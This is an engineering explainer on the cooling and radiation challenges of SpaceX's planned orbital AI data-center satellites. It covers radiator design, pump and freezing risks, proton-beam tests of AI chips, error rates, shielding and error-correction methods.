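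If a pump stops, the chips overheat within seconds. A Rubin chip gives off 1.8 kilowatts, enough to warm a kilogram of copper by almost 5 °C a second, and it normally runs only 15 to 20 °C below the temperature at which it must slow down. A second pump therefore has to be running already or start almost at once. Otherwise the satellite must cut the computing load, and software must restart the work later. The pumps also have to run continuously for five years, or about 44,000 hours, with nobody to replace a worn bearing.

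The radiator has to fold up to fit inside Starship, so the coolant must cross each hinge through a flexible hose or a metal bellows. These parts have to survive launch vibration, bend once and then last for years without leaking. A jammed hinge could be as bad as a leak, because panels that stay folded face each other and shed very little heat. Engineers can add spare springs and unfold each radiator on the ground before launch, but gravity makes such tests imperfect for a large, light structure.

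### Too cold, then too hot

A radiator sized for the full computing load can get cold enough to freeze its coolant when the load is small. With the chips off, a panel warmed only by the Earth would settle at about −112 °C, cold enough to freeze even ammonia. Keeping the June radiator at 0 °C would take about 55 kilowatts of heat, nearly half the average computing load. If the coolant were pure water, it would start to freeze in the tubes whenever the load stayed below 55 kilowatts for long. Ammonia would need only about 9 kilowatts to stay liquid.

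The panel would also cool quickly, because it is light and stores little heat. Suppose the radiator and its plumbing weigh 400 kilograms and store about as much heat per kilogram as aluminum does. If the chips stopped and the panel received no heat from the rest of the satellite, it would cool from its usual 53 °C to 0 °C in less than five minutes. After 20 minutes, the longest period of darkness at an altitude of 600 kilometers, it would be at about −65 °C. Idling the chips in the Earth's shadow would save battery power but risk freezing the coolant.

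Conventional methods can reduce the risk of freezing. A valve can send most of the coolant around the panel instead of through it, though any liquid left in the tubes may still freeze. Batteries can run heaters or keep some chips working. Supplying 9 kilowatts for 20 minutes takes only 3 kilowatt-hours. During a longer shutdown in sunlight, the satellite could turn one face of the radiator toward the Sun to warm it.

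Repeated warming and cooling also strains the structure. AI1 would pass through Earth's shadow about 1,300 times during the three months or so when its orbit crosses it. A ten-meter aluminum tube shrinks by 2.3 centimeters when it cools by 100 degrees Celsius, while a carbon-fiber panel hardly changes length, so a rigid bond between them would eventually crack. Bends in the tubes can absorb the movement, and keeping the chips busy in the dark would reduce it by keeping the tubes warmer.

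A sudden rise in the load can overheat the coolant instead. According to Nvidia, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20 times more energy storage to steady its power supply, but that storage can't absorb the heat of a long burst of computing. If the August satellite's load rose from 175 to 250 kilowatts, and its radiator and computer together weighed about a ton, the radiator would warm from 54 °C to the coolant limit of 60 °C in a little over a minute.

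SpaceX could lengthen these bursts with wax, which absorbs a lot of heat as it melts. A hundred kilograms of paraffin would absorb the extra 75 kilowatts for about four and a half minutes. After that, the satellite would have to run below its maximum load until the wax hardened again. For a computer that serves many users at once, it may be easier not to run at peak power.

Aging coatings are a smaller problem than on most spacecraft. Ultraviolet light slowly darkens white paint, so it absorbs more sunlight, but a panel edge-on to the Sun receives very little sunlight. A loss of emissivity would matter more. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.85, the panel would run about 5 °C hotter at the same load, or shed almost 6 percent less heat at the same temperature. That would use up most of the 7 to 9 percent margin that AI1 has at the coolant limit. Making the radiator larger from the start would compensate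 for the loss.

### The space station's record

The closest precedent is the space station's main cooling system, which pumps ammonia through two loops. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, the system sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million. That is 166 watts per square meter of panel. AI1 would have to shed more than eight times as much per square meter at its June peak, mostly by running much hotter. At Forethought's figure of 13 watts per kilogram, a 70-kilowatt system would weigh about 5.4 tons.

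The station's loops have run since 2006, which is strong evidence that pumped cooling can work in orbit for decades, though the loops have needed repairs. In July 2010, the station lost half its cooling when a pump failed in one of the main loops, and astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. A valve inside the replacement pump failed in December 2013, and the crew made two more spacewalks to install another pump. Astronauts also replaced a pump unit on a spacewalk in May 2013, after ammonia leaked from a separate loop that cools part of the solar power system.

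A Starlink satellite is designed to last about five years. If AI1 has a similar life, the station pump that lasted three years would have failed too early. The station's parts were designed in the 1990s, and a handful of them can't fairly predict AI1's failure rate. SpaceX can also improve its pumps with each batch of satellites, which NASA could not. But the station had spare pumps on hand and a crew to install them, while AI1 has to carry its spares already connected.

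### Does Starlink prove the point?

Musk told SpaceNews in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" and pointed to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, according to Tom's Hardware. In June he argued that an AI satellite is easier to design than a Starlink one because it doesn't have the complex antennas.

The usual reply is that each Starlink satellite handles far less power, and it is a good one, because each satellite has to shed only its own heat. Ten thousand satellites that each shed a few kilowatts show that SpaceX can build reliable small cooling systems, but they are weak evidence that it can cool one that sheds 120 kilowatts. The gap is smaller for Starlink V3, a larger model whose technology AI1 borrows. Forethought puts the output of V3's solar array at about 50 kilowatts, and Gaalema and colleagues estimate 60. AI1 would still have to shed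 two to three times as much heat on average, most of it from a single box of chips. The satellites Musk cited in March were also older, smaller models, since V3 is built to fly on Starship.

SpaceX has a closer precedent in its Dragon capsule, which pumps coolant to radiators on the outside of its trunk. The company has already built such a loop and relied on it to fly crews. But Dragon sheds only a few kilowatts, and its missions last months rather than years.

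Forethought is fairly optimistic about cooling, but argues that orbital data centers require more than adding chips to existing satellites, because the higher heat load requires a new thermal design. The first flights should provide better evidence. According to Quartz, SpaceX told investors that it would use them to confirm that the technology works.

### How much would the radiator weigh?

AI1 would be impractical with a radiator built like the station's. In their analysis for Forethought, Parrack and Moorhouse say they think modern panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, 13 to 28 times as much as station-era ones. The table applies each value to AI1's June peak of 150 kilowatts, except in the last row, which applies Forethought's panel weights to SpaceX's announced radiator area.

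| Type of radiator | Heat shed per kilogram | Mass for 150 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Station-era | 13 W | 11.5 tons |
| Carbon composite, as tested on the ground by NASA | About 90 W | 1.7 tons |
| Forethought, low estimate (panel at 20 °C) | 170 W | 0.88 tons |
| Forethought, high estimate (panel at 40 °C) | 360 W | 0.42 tons |
| AI1's 110 m² at Forethought's panel weights | 380 to 570 W | 0.26 to 0.40 tons |

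The whole satellite should weigh about two tons, so a radiator from the space station's era would be too heavy. The composite that NASA tested would leave almost no mass for the half-ton computer or the solar array. A radiator within Forethought's range is feasible, and AI1's would be lighter still because its panel runs hotter.

Forethought's estimate starts from a carbon-fiber panel of 1.6 to 2.4 kilograms per square meter and adds 50 percent for pipes, pumps and fluid. Its heat calculation has two flaws that partly cancel out. It treats white paint as if it reflected the Earth's infrared, which overstates the cooling by almost 50 watts per square meter, but it also assumes that one face is in full sunlight, which adds 123 watts of heat that an edge-on panel would avoid. The weight estimate is less certain, because Forethought doesn't mention debris shielding, hinges or a second loop in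 its allowance for plumbing, and nobody has flown a radiator of this kind at this size. Even if these extras doubled the mass, AI1's radiator would weigh 0.5 to 0.8 tons, which is heavy but plausible.

### Putting the chips on the back of the solar array

Gaalema and colleagues' design, which puts the chips and radiator on the back of the solar array, would eliminate the pumps, hinged pipes and separate radiator. Each panel contains a sealed vapor chamber only 2 millimeters thick. Heat from the chips evaporates the water inside, the vapor spreads across the panel and condenses on the cooler parts of the back wall, and a fine mesh draws the liquid back to the chips. The radiating surface is only about 5 degrees cooler than the chips.

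The main saving in mass comes from using the vapor chamber both as a radiator and as a support for the solar cells, which can then be very thin. The chamber alone weighs 2.4 kilograms per square meter, which works out at about 144 watts per kilogram, worse than Forethought's range for a separate radiator. But with the cells and chips included, a square meter weighs 3.1 kilograms, and the whole satellite would provide 112 kilowatts of computing per ton, compared with 70 for AI1.

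A puncture would also do less harm. Each satellite would have about 16,600 panels, so if a hole emptied one chamber, the satellite would lose one kilowatt out of 16,000, and the computer could route its work around the failed panel.

However, this design makes the solar cells less efficient. An ordinary solar array sheds its waste heat from both sides, but here the chips cover the back. Gaalema and colleagues expect the cells to run at 66 °C instead of 27 °C, which would lower their efficiency from 30 to 27 percent. A vapor chamber can also carry heat only about a meter, which limits the size of each panel.

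The design also wrongly assumes that a satellite in dawn-dusk orbit never enters the Earth's shadow. At the planned altitude of 1,000 kilometers, it would sometimes be in the dark for up to 13 minutes. With the chips off, the water would start to freeze after five or six minutes. The film of water is thin enough that the chamber might survive freezing, but it would have to survive it hundreds of times unless the satellite had batteries to keep its panels warm.

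The biggest obstacle is that almost none of the hardware exists. The mass figures are based on custom versions of every component. The satellite would be a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long that unrolls as gas inflates tubes along its edges. A much smaller version could test the vapor chambers and the effects of shadow.

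## What does space radiation do to AI chips?

Radiation in orbit consists mostly of fast protons, electrons and heavier atomic nuclei. When one of these particles crosses a chip, it knocks electrons loose from the atoms along its path. Chips compute by moving tiny amounts of charge, so this stray charge can change a result or crash a program. It can also slowly degrade the transistors.

### Where the particles come from

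Most of the damaging particles at 600 kilometers are protons that the Earth's magnetic field has trapped in the inner Van Allen belt, a ring around the planet. Most of the belt lies above 1,000 kilometers. But because the center of the magnetic field is more than 500 kilometers from the center of the Earth, the belt dips to within a few hundred kilometers of the ground over Brazil and the South Atlantic. Engineers call this region the South Atlantic Anomaly. A satellite in a near-polar orbit crosses it several times a day, often for about ten minutes, and spends roughly a twentieth of its time there.

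Solar storms add protons in bursts. The fastest arrive within an hour of an eruption on the Sun, and the flow can last for days. Cosmic rays, which come from outside the solar system, are much rarer but arrive constantly, and many have too much energy for any practical shield to stop. About 1 percent of them are nuclei heavier than helium. These nuclei do harm far out of proportion to their number, because the charge a particle frees rises with the square of its own charge. An iron nucleus frees almost 700 times as many electrons per micrometer as a proton of the same speed.

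A near-polar orbit is exposed to more radiation than the space station's because of the shape of Earth's magnetic field. The field runs parallel to the ground near the equator and deflects most incoming particles, but near the poles it points almost straight down, and particles can follow it to low altitudes. AI1 would spend about a third of its time above 60 degrees of latitude, while the station never goes beyond 52. The station also flies about 200 kilometers lower, where the radiation in the South Atlantic Anomaly is weaker.

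Engineers measure absorbed radiation in rads, where one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram (0.01 gray). *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) presents Google's plan to fly its own AI chips in close formations of satellites. It estimates that chips in a sun-synchronous orbit would receive about 150 rad a year behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum. The dose inside the space station is around 10 rad a year, partly because its walls and equipment provide more shielding. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hewlett Packard Enterprise has run commercial high-performance computers on the station. This is encouraging, although those computers were exposed to much less radiation than AI1's would be.

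Google's figure is for an altitude of about 650 kilometers, but the FCC has allowed Starmind satellites up to 1,002. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, calculate a dose of about 1,000 rad a year at 1,600 kilometers, behind 20 millimeters of water and aluminum. If the dose rises by a constant percentage per kilometer between 650 and 1,600 kilometers, it would be about 300 rad a year at 1,000 kilometers. This estimate is rough because the two figures assume different shields.

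### How dose wears a chip out

Total ionizing dose damages the thin insulating layers around a chip's transistors. When a particle frees electrons there, they soon drift away, but some of the positive charge they leave behind can stay for years. As this charge builds up, it changes the voltage at which nearby transistors switch and lets current leak through transistors that should be off. The chip uses more power, then starts to make errors, and may eventually stop working.

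At 150 rad a year, a chip would absorb 750 rad in five years. That dose would probably kill a person who received it all at once. It would warm silicon by only about a hundredth of a degree, so the harm to the chip comes from where the radiation leaves charge rather than from heat.

Small transistors help here because their thinner insulators trap less charge. Memory is often more delicate. An AI chip's main memory stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and extra leakage drains the capacitor sooner.

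### What a single particle can do

A single-event upset flips one or more bits without damaging the hardware. A fast proton usually frees too little charge to flip a bit directly. Very rarely, it hits a silicon nucleus, and the fragments leave a short, dense trail of charge that can flip one bit or several.

If the flipped bit is in the circuits that control the chip, the processor may hang until something restarts it. Engineers call this a functional interrupt. The chip loses computing time and any unsaved work.

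Latch-up is worse. The layers of a chip form unintended switches between the power supply and ground that normally stay off. A particle can turn one on, and current flows until the power is cut or the circuit burns out. The lowest-voltage parts of modern processors are fairly safe, because a switch usually needs about a volt to stay on. But circuits that connect a processor to other components often run at higher voltages, and power converters at much higher ones.

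Some upsets are hard to notice. Memory in data centers uses error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect a flipped bit and often restore it. These codes protect stored numbers but not the arithmetic that produces them. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) traces what happens in an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, when a particle strikes the circuits that multiply and add. The strike changes a bit of the sum, and the chip stores the wrong sum in protected memory as if it were correct, without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

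Radiation can flip the top bit of a 32-bit sum, which changes it by about two billion. In beam experiments on AI chips, radiation has also corrupted whole rectangular blocks of the output. Once later steps round the numbers, software can no longer recover the exact error.

### Do smaller transistors flip more easily?

Benjamin Lee, who warns about the newest chips, is right that they use less charge to represent a 1. That charge equals the circuit's capacitance multiplied by its voltage, and both have fallen as transistors have shrunk.

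But a smaller transistor is also a smaller target, and it collects less of the charge that a particle leaves behind. For a long time this second effect was the stronger one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that sensitivity to radiation has historically decreased, but that the trend does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation of chips. (The name of a generation no longer corresponds to any real length on the chip.)

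So Lee's argument would not have held for most earlier generations of chips, but it may hold for Starmind's. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin on a 3-nanometer process, just past the point where the improvement ended. Neither Lee nor Google gives measurements for chips that new, so it isn't clear whether bits in Rubin flip more often than bits in older chips or about as often.

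The number of upsets also depends on the number of transistors. Rubin has about 336 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, so if their transistors were equally sensitive, Rubin would have about four times as many upsets. But Nvidia claims, according to Engadget, that its Vera Rubin module for space provides up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100. For an operator selling answers, the error rate per answer is more useful than the rate per chip, and it could be lower with Rubin if Nvidia's claim holds in practice.

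### Google's test of an AI chip in a proton beam

Google has published the most detailed test so far of a data-center AI chip under radiation, and it calls the results the first of their kind. Google tested Trillium, the sixth generation of the tensor processing unit (TPU) it designs for its own data centers.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a standard Trillium system and its host server with a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 centimeters wide and covered the whole chip package, including the memory stacked beside the processor. The chips ran at full power with their heat sinks on. To avoid the largest heat sink, the team fired the beam from below, through a millimeter of aluminum, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board. The protons lost some of their energy on the way, so the chip received a mixture of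 energies, as it would in orbit.

During the exposure, the chips ran stress tests of the memory and the arithmetic circuits, as well as a complete transformer, the type of AI model behind chatbots. The memory tests recorded errors and kept running, while the other programs stopped at the first significant error. The beam delivered a year's dose in about 75 minutes at its weakest setting and in 9 seconds at its strongest.

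The chips survived the expected five-year dose of 750 rad. The high-bandwidth memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rad, or 2.7 times the expected dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the most that any one chip received, which would take a century to accumulate at 150 rad a year.

Older tests support the same conclusion. According to Bargatin and colleagues, NASA found no permanent failures in commercial graphics chips at doses up to 6,000 rad, although the chips sometimes had to be reset or rebooted.

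The figure of 150 rad a year is an estimate from a model of the orbit, and the memory was the weakest part in Google's tests. Later accounts make these results sound a little better than they were. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), for example, describes the 150 rad as something Google observed and the memory results as equally encouraging. The memory's margin also depends on altitude. At 1,000 kilometers the dose would be roughly 300 rad a year, or 1,500 rad over five years, which is much closer to the 2,000 rad at which the memory became irregular. SpaceX could add shielding or fly lower, but it can't assume that Google's margin applies to the whole constellation.

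Errors were a bigger problem than wear. When running the transformer and similar workloads, a chip produced one silent error per 14 to 20 rad, depending on the program, with an average of about one per 17 rad. A dose of 17 rad corresponds to about 130 million protons passing through each square centimeter of the chip. Most of these errors came from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. The high-bandwidth memory had an error too large for its correcting code about once every 44 rad, averaged over 203 such errors. Google could not reliably count the errors the code corrected, because the memory reports them only above a threshold set by the manufacturer.

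### From one chip to a thousand satellites

Dividing the yearly dose in orbit by the dose per error gives the number of errors a chip makes each year. At 150 rad a year and 17 rad per silent error, one chip makes about 8.8 silent errors a year. A satellite with 72 such chips makes about 635 a year, and a thousand such satellites make about 635,000.

The table does the same for the other faults Google measured. It assumes that Rubin is exactly as sensitive to radiation as Trillium, and that each of the satellite's 36 ordinary processors, with its memory, behaves like Google's host server.

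| Fault | Dose per fault | One chip or server | One satellite | A thousand satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 17 rad | Every 41 days | Every 14 hours | Every 50 seconds |
| Uncorrectable error in high-bandwidth memory | 44 rad | Every 107 days | Every 36 hours | Every 2 minutes |
| AI chip crashes | 5,000 rad | Every 33 years | Every 5 to 6 months | Every 4 hours |
| Host processor crashes | 450 rad | Every 3 years | Every month | Every 44 minutes |
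| Host memory causes a crash | 400 rad | Every 2.7 years | Every 27 days | Every 39 minutes |

For inference, these numbers look tolerable. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip performing one inference a second would make a silent error in about one of every 3 million inferences, which they consider probably acceptable. With every chip working at that pace, the satellite would perform about 6 million inferences a day, and radiation would corrupt one or two of them. Language models make far more mistakes even without radiation. A satellite used to approve payments or control machinery would need a stricter standard.

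The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. A wrong sum usually spoils only one answer, but if it enters the stored record of a long conversation, it can affect every later reply. A flipped bit in the model's parameters could affect every user until the satellite reloads the model, although the memory's error-correcting code makes this much less likely.

Training is much more vulnerable to errors, because the chips constantly exchange data and one chip's wrong number can spread to all the others. Google says the effect on training needs more study. Crashes and uncorrectable memory errors would also stop the run. Engadget notes that even on the ground, hardware failures interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 as often as every three hours. That run used about 16,000 H100s. In orbit, at the rate Google measured, the same number of Trillium chips would have an uncorrectable memory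 error every nine or ten minutes.

Rubin's actual rates could be quite different. It has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, nine times as much as Trillium. If uncorrectable errors rise in proportion, a satellite would have one every four hours instead of every 36. But Rubin's memory is also newer, and its error correction may work better or worse, so finding the actual rate would require testing.

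The error rate also varies with a satellite's position. A satellite spends a twentieth of its time in the South Atlantic Anomaly. If it receives nearly all its dose there, its error rate inside the anomaly is about 20 times the average. The 72-chip satellite would then make a silent error about every 40 minutes inside the anomaly and very few silent errors elsewhere. Operators know in advance when each satellite will cross the anomaly, which makes the problem easier to manage.

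### What chips in orbit have shown so far

The best-known test in orbit is Starcloud-1, a satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100 on board. Starcloud says the chip was the first H100 in space and 100 times as powerful as any earlier AI processor there. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim was to test whether such a chip could work reliably despite the vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling.

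IBM's *One giant leap for AI* reports that the chip ran Gemma, a small language model from Google, and trained NanoGPT, an even smaller one, on the works of Shakespeare. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's founder, said that heat and radiation had made people doubt an H100 could run in space, and that "we have proved that both are solvable issues."

The published evidence on radiation doesn't go that far. Before launch, Starcloud tested H100s in particle accelerators to find out where they failed, and adjusted its shielding accordingly. Johnston says data from the satellite has since confirmed those choices and shown how thick the shielding needs to be. But he called the exact specifications a secret and gave IBM no error counts, so outsiders can't compare the H100 with Trillium or estimate how many errors 72 chips would have.

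Even complete data from Starcloud-1 would be a limited guide to Starmind's error rate. At Google's rates, a single chip would make about nine silent errors a year, but chance could easily make that six or twelve, and the satellite would detect them only if it checked its results. Its orbit is also tilted about 45 degrees to the equator, so it never passes near the poles, where solar storms do most of their damage. Starcloud-1 does show that a data-center chip can start up and run real programs in orbit.

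Chinese researchers have published more operating data, but mainly about problems other than radiation. Li and colleagues analyzed telemetry from commercial processors on the satellite BUPT-1 and found that heat and available energy limited how much computing they could do. They list radiation among the reasons why satellites need ways to recover from faults remotely, but they don't highlight measurements of error rates. The processors were also much less powerful than a rack of Rubins.

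### What a proton beam leaves out

Heavy ions are the most important omission. A proton beam reproduces most of the radiation a chip would meet in the South Atlantic Anomaly, but not the iron nuclei in cosmic rays, which can free enough charge to cause faults that protons rarely or never cause. Google's calculation also assumes that each rad in orbit causes as many errors as a rad from the beam. A heavy ion can cause an error while adding almost nothing to the yearly dose, so the true error rate could be higher than Google calculated.

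This matters most for latch-up. Google reported no permanent failures, but its sample was small. Suppose the only evidence were the one chip that survived 15,000 rad. Under a standard statistical rule for tests with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three failures per 15,000 rad, or one destroyed chip per 5,000 rad. That is about 3 percent of chips a year, or two chips a year on each satellite. The other chips Google tested would lower this limit, and the true rate may be close to zero, but the limit applies only to protons. Forethought assumes that orbital data centers lose about 9 percent of their computing power each year to latch-up, ordinary chip failures and mechanical faults combined.

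Solar storms would also raise the error rate well above its average. A series of storms in October 1989 sent roughly a billion protons with energies above 60 million electronvolts through each square centimeter of space near the Earth. If a near-polar satellite received a third of them, its dose would be about 40 rad by Google's conversion from protons to dose, or three months' worth in ten days. The example satellite would make about 170 silent errors in that time instead of 17, most of them in the worst hours. The storms would affect every satellite in the constellation at the same time, so moving work between satellites would help much less than it does with the anomaly.

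The Sun's activity peaked around 2024 and should reach its minimum around 2030, so the first satellites, if launched in late 2027, would spend most of their five years in a quiet period, when solar storms are less common. Large storms can still happen then, and cosmic rays are somewhat stronger when the Sun is quiet.

A short test can't reproduce years of service either. Even Google's weakest beam delivered radiation about 7,000 times as fast as the orbit would. This probably exaggerates the damage to most processors, because some of the trapped charge leaks away over months. But certain transistors used in power supplies degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly. The test also didn't combine radiation with five years of heat, which ages chips too.

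An AI1 satellite also contains other electronics besides its 72 AI chips. GeekRadar reports that Kyber Galaxy has 18 compute blades and nine switch blades, which carry data between the processors. A fault in a switch could interrupt many chips at once, and a burned-out power converter could disable a whole blade. Nvidia says the system can tolerate radiation and recover after a particle strike, but GeekRadar points out that customers also need to know how often the system has to stop.

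## How do SpaceX and Nvidia plan to protect the chips?

Engineers can shield a chip from radiation, build it to resist radiation, or correct the errors that radiation causes. Nvidia promises radiation resistance and error recovery for Kyber Galaxy, and SpaceX plans its own radiation-resistant chip. Neither company has published an error rate or the thickness of its shielding.

### Metal and coolant as shields

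A charged particle loses energy in metal by knocking electrons off atoms, and it stops if the metal is thick enough. Doubling a proton's energy more than triples the thickness of aluminum needed to stop it.

The computer that needs shielding is fairly small. An NVL72 rack on the ground takes up about 1.4 cubic meters, so a computer a third that size would have a surface area of about 4 square meters. Aluminum shielding around it would weigh about 11 kilograms per millimeter of thickness.

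| Aluminum around the box | Mass | Stops protons up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 33 kg | 25 million electronvolts |
| 10 mm | 110 kg | 50 million electronvolts |
| 30 mm | 350 kg | 90 million electronvolts |
| 50 mm | 600 kg | 120 million electronvolts |

The first few millimeters of shielding reduce the dose most, because they stop most of the electrons and low-energy protons, which are by far the most numerous particles. Behind 3 millimeters of aluminum, a chip in this kind of orbit typically absorbs about 1,000 rad a year, compared with Google's estimate of 150 behind 10 millimeters. Going from 10 to 30 millimeters might only halve the dose, and it would add 240 kilograms to a satellite of about two tons.

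Shielding reduces bit flips less than it reduces radiation dose, because the protons most likely to flip a bit are fast enough to get through the metal. Many cosmic rays have energies of at least a billion electronvolts, enough for a proton to cross about one and a half meters of aluminum. A thick shield can also cause some errors, because a fast particle that hits a nucleus in the metal can send neutrons and other fragments into the chips.

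Materials rich in hydrogen stop more protons per kilogram than aluminum does and produce fewer fragments. About 2 centimeters of water around the box would shield it as well as 10 millimeters of aluminum and weigh 85 kilograms instead of 110. But AI1's coolant runs through fine channels and narrow tubes, so it would cover only part of the box unless SpaceX added a tank or a jacket.

The computer's own mass also helps shield its chips. Half a ton of equipment in half a cubic meter is about as dense as water, so a chip in the middle has as much material around it as 10 centimeters of aluminum would provide. A chip at the edge has much less on its outer side. Designers could put the most sensitive parts in the middle or cover only the memory with thick metal, since memory was the first part to show problems in Google's test.

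Flying at 650 kilometers instead of 1,000 would also roughly halve the dose, without adding any metal.

### Hardened chips and SpaceX's D3

Chip designers can make the circuit itself more resistant to radiation. They can store each bit at several linked points, so that a strike on one point doesn't flip the bit. They can also put insulation between the layers that cause latch-up, and choose insulators that trap less charge. These measures take up space on the chip and use power. The market for hardened processors is also small, so they are far behind commercial ones.

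NASA is trying to narrow the gap with a new hardened processor that JPL says has up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers. According to *Space Grade Chips*, a blog post by the technology company SoftwareSeni, the commercial version performs about 2 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Kyber Galaxy's advertised peak works out to 50,000 trillion operations a second per Rubin, on simpler 4-bit numbers. The hardened processor uses far less power, but a Rubin that ran every calculation three times would still be thousands of times faster. This speed advantage is the best argument for sending commercial AI chips into orbit and correcting their errors.

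SpaceX hopes to combine the speed of an AI chip with some protection against radiation. In March Musk presented Terafab, a chip-making project for SpaceX and Tesla. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Terafab's two planned chips would be a high-power design for space. Musk calls this chip D3. According to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX offers details on orbital data center satellites*, it would have radiation protection, run hotter than chips on the ground, and make up the "vast majority" of production at the project's first factory, in Austin, Texas.

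Musk wants a chip that can run hotter to save radiator mass, S&P Global reports. To halve the area of a radiator that now runs at 60 °C, SpaceX would have to run it at about 123 °C. If the temperature difference between coolant and chip stayed the same as in Rubin, the chip would be at about 165 °C, well above the 105 °C at which Rubin has to slow down. A chip that could run at 125 °C would allow a radiator about a fifth smaller.

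Heat also makes chips more vulnerable to radiation. It makes latch-up more likely and adds to the leakage that radiation causes. Its one benefit is that trapped charge escapes from the insulators faster.

D3 is a planned chip that had no published architecture, no timeline and no assigned manufacturer when SemiWiki reviewed it. Musk announced in August that Nvidia would supply the chips, so Starmind's first satellites don't depend on D3.

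### Correcting errors in memory and arithmetic

The simplest check on stored data is one extra bit that records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If any single bit flips, the record no longer matches, which shows that there is an error but not where it is. Several such checks, each covering a different set of bits, can locate the error. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit or detect two.

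A particle can flip several neighboring cells at once, which is more than this code can correct. Designers therefore assign neighboring cells to different groups of 64, so each group has only one error. The hardware can also periodically read the whole memory and fix single errors before a second appears in the same group.

These codes miss errors in the arithmetic, and the most general remedy for those is to repeat the calculation. If two runs disagree, an error has occurred, and with three runs the computer can take the majority result.

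Repeating a computation catches errors only if the runs are independent. *Radshield*, a post on the computing blog Dangling Pointers, gives the example of three processor cores that share a cache (a small, fast memory) with no error correction. If a bit flips in the cache, all three cores read the same wrong number and agree on the wrong answer.

The blog post is about Radshield, a research project that uses software to protect ordinary processors in space. It divides a job into tasks and records which data each task uses, so that copies running at the same time don't rely on the same vulnerable data. *Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space* reports that this was 1.4 to 35.5 times as efficient as standard triple repetition in tests on encryption, data compression and positioning. Eliminating the repetition would only triple efficiency, so the largest gains must come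 partly from reducing other work, such as reloading data between runs. AI models on graphics chips work very differently, so these figures may not apply to them.

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and there is a much cheaper check for that:

1. Add up each column of the first matrix and attach the sums to it as an extra row.
2. Multiply the enlarged matrix by the second one as usual.
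3. Add up each column of the result and compare the sums with the extra row.

The extra row should match the column sums. If they differ in one column, the chip made an error there. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the extra row adds only 0.1 percent to the multiplication, though adding up the columns also takes some time. Rounding makes the sums differ slightly even when nothing has gone wrong, so the software has to ignore small differences and will miss some small errors. These usually do the least harm.

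### Restarting a chip before it burns out

A restart clears most faults that error correction can't fix. Engineers usually give a computer a watchdog, a separate timer that the software resets every few seconds. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. An inference computer that restarts loses only the answers it was working on, and it can reload the model from storage.

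Latch-up needs a faster response, because the computer has to cut the power before the chip burns out. According to Radshield, the early sign is a slight rise in current. This would be hard to detect on a Rubin, because a latch-up may add less than one amp to a current that reaches about 2,000 amps at full power and changes constantly with the workload. It would help to monitor each part of the chip's power supply separately, and to pause the chip briefly to check its idle current.

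### What Nvidia has announced

Kyber Galaxy contains 72 Rubin AI chips and 36 ordinary processors called Vera. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) notes that CNBC reported 32 Veras, but Nvidia's announcement gives 36. The name is confusing because Nvidia also uses "Kyber" for a different, ground-based rack with 144 AI chips.

The orbital computer, Kyber Galaxy, has the same number of processors as the ground version of the NVL72. The main change is that a circuit board called a midplane links the computing units to the switches, replacing the spine of cables in the ground rack. According to GeekRadar, this lets Nvidia pack everything more tightly. Using fewer cables should also mean fewer parts that launch vibration can shake loose.

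Nvidia's target is a third of the ground system's mass and volume. Ian Buck, who runs the company's data-center computing business, told reporters that the orbital version weighs about half a metric ton. That figure almost certainly excludes the radiators, solar arrays and other satellite hardware, although TechSpot calls this unclear. The whole AI1 should weigh about two tons, and Nvidia leaves the cooling and solar arrays to its partners. If the half ton includes a 10-millimeter aluminum shell, the shell would be about a fifth of that weight.

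Nvidia lists radiation tolerance, recovery from single-event upsets and low-outgassing materials as protections for use in space. Plastics and glues outgas, or release vapor, in a vacuum, and the vapor can leave a film on lenses and solar cells. The company is also planning a smaller version based on its NVL4 system, which has four AI chips. NVIDIA (2026) describes the work with SpaceX as a reference architecture, a design that other space companies can build on.

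"Radiation tolerance" means little without a stated dose. A chip that tolerates 1,000 rad would barely survive five years at 650 kilometers and might fail within four years at 1,000 kilometers. Nvidia has not published the dose a Rubin can absorb, how often it makes silent errors, or how it responds to heavy ions. It also has not said whether the orbital Rubins differ from the ones it sells for use on the ground. They may not differ much, because the system could recover from upsets through error correction and restarts, without new transistors.

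Nvidia has been more specific about Thor, a smaller processor for robots and vehicles. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Thor "radiation approved" at a conference in March, according to SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*. Nvidia also says its AI hardware has been used in orbit since 2018, from small Jetson computers to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 (NVIDIA, 2026). None of this shows how the newer and larger Rubin would behave there.

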